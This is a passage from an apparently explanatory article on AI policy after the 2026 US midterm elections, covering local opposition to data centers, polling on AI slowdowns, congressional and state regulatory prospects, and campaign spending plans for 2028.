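The researchers also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight percent of respondents mentioned environmental concerns, such as the use of scarce water. Fifteen percent mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 percent mentioned utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Most of these complaints would apply equally to a large factory, and a company could address many of them by paying for its own power plant, recycling its water and building farther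 from houses.

Opposition to data centers reflected people's views of AI as well as local costs. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expect it to help society were more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thinks data centers represent several fears, including losing one's job to AI and the power of "Big Tech oligarchs." A planning meeting may be the only place where people worried about AI can have a say on it.

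None of these pollsters asked whether companies should develop AI more slowly. A person who believes that AI will harm society may want better labels on fake videos, a tax on AI companies, or a ban on chatbots for children, and none of these requires slower progress. To measure support for a slowdown, a pollster would have to mention its drawbacks, for example by asking whether companies should delay more capable models for a year even if new medicines also came later. The midterms therefore gave politicians a good reason to regulate the industry, but no clear evidence of how fast voters wanted AI to develop.

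Voters may slow AI anyway, whether or not they mean to, by opposing the data centers that house the enormous numbers of chips needed to train and run models. The average data center project now takes 33 percent longer to complete because of public opposition, slow grid connections and similar problems, according to a GlobalData report that Newcomer cites. Companies can move projects to places with less opposition, including other countries, so the effect on the most capable models may be small. Delays caused by anger about water and noise would also be a crude precaution, because they would hold back a hospital's AI system as much as a dangerous frontier model and wouldn't require anyone to test either.

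### What the new majorities can do

From January, Democrats will control both the House (with at least 259 seats) and the Senate (with 56). They will choose which bills get hearings, and their committee chairs can demand documents and testimony from AI companies. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Ed Markey joked the companies would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas." Democrats can use these powers without Republican votes or Trump's signature, so investigations of accidents like the July break-in are the most likely early result.

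Passing a law will be much harder. Democrats would need four more votes to end a Senate filibuster and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. If every member voted, an override would take at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Democrats also disagree about how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority.

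Laws about data centers have better prospects than laws about frontier models. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct regulators to protect households from the cost of supplying data centers with power. If the permitting changes sped up approvals, accelerationists could support a law that also addressed voters' most practical complaint.

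States can act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data center construction in Texas, which was expected to provide about a quarter of the new American capacity due by 2030. Accelerationists therefore have more to gain from federal preemption of state laws than they did before the election, but they now need a Democratic Congress to pass it.

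### Plans for 2028

Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign. Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose candidates the industry supports. Miller and colleagues report that Carson predicts AI safety will be a "litmus test" in 2028, and that politicians in both parties will have to be critical of the technology industry.

Leicht thinks accelerationists need to spend their money differently. He argues that populists are likely to campaign against AI in the 2028 presidential primaries, and that moderates will need a record of sensible regulation to defend. He wants accelerationists to help pass a substantial law in 2027, probably including outside oversight and help for workers, and then support the politicians who voted for it. He doubts that Leading the Future's donors will agree, and would like other investors to start a more moderate group.

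The balance of money may also change. Leicht expected Anthropic and OpenAI employees who favor safety rules to donate much more once their companies went public, and Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks after the midterms. Andreessen and Horowitz can easily afford to refill Leading the Future's account, but they may no longer count on outspending the other side.
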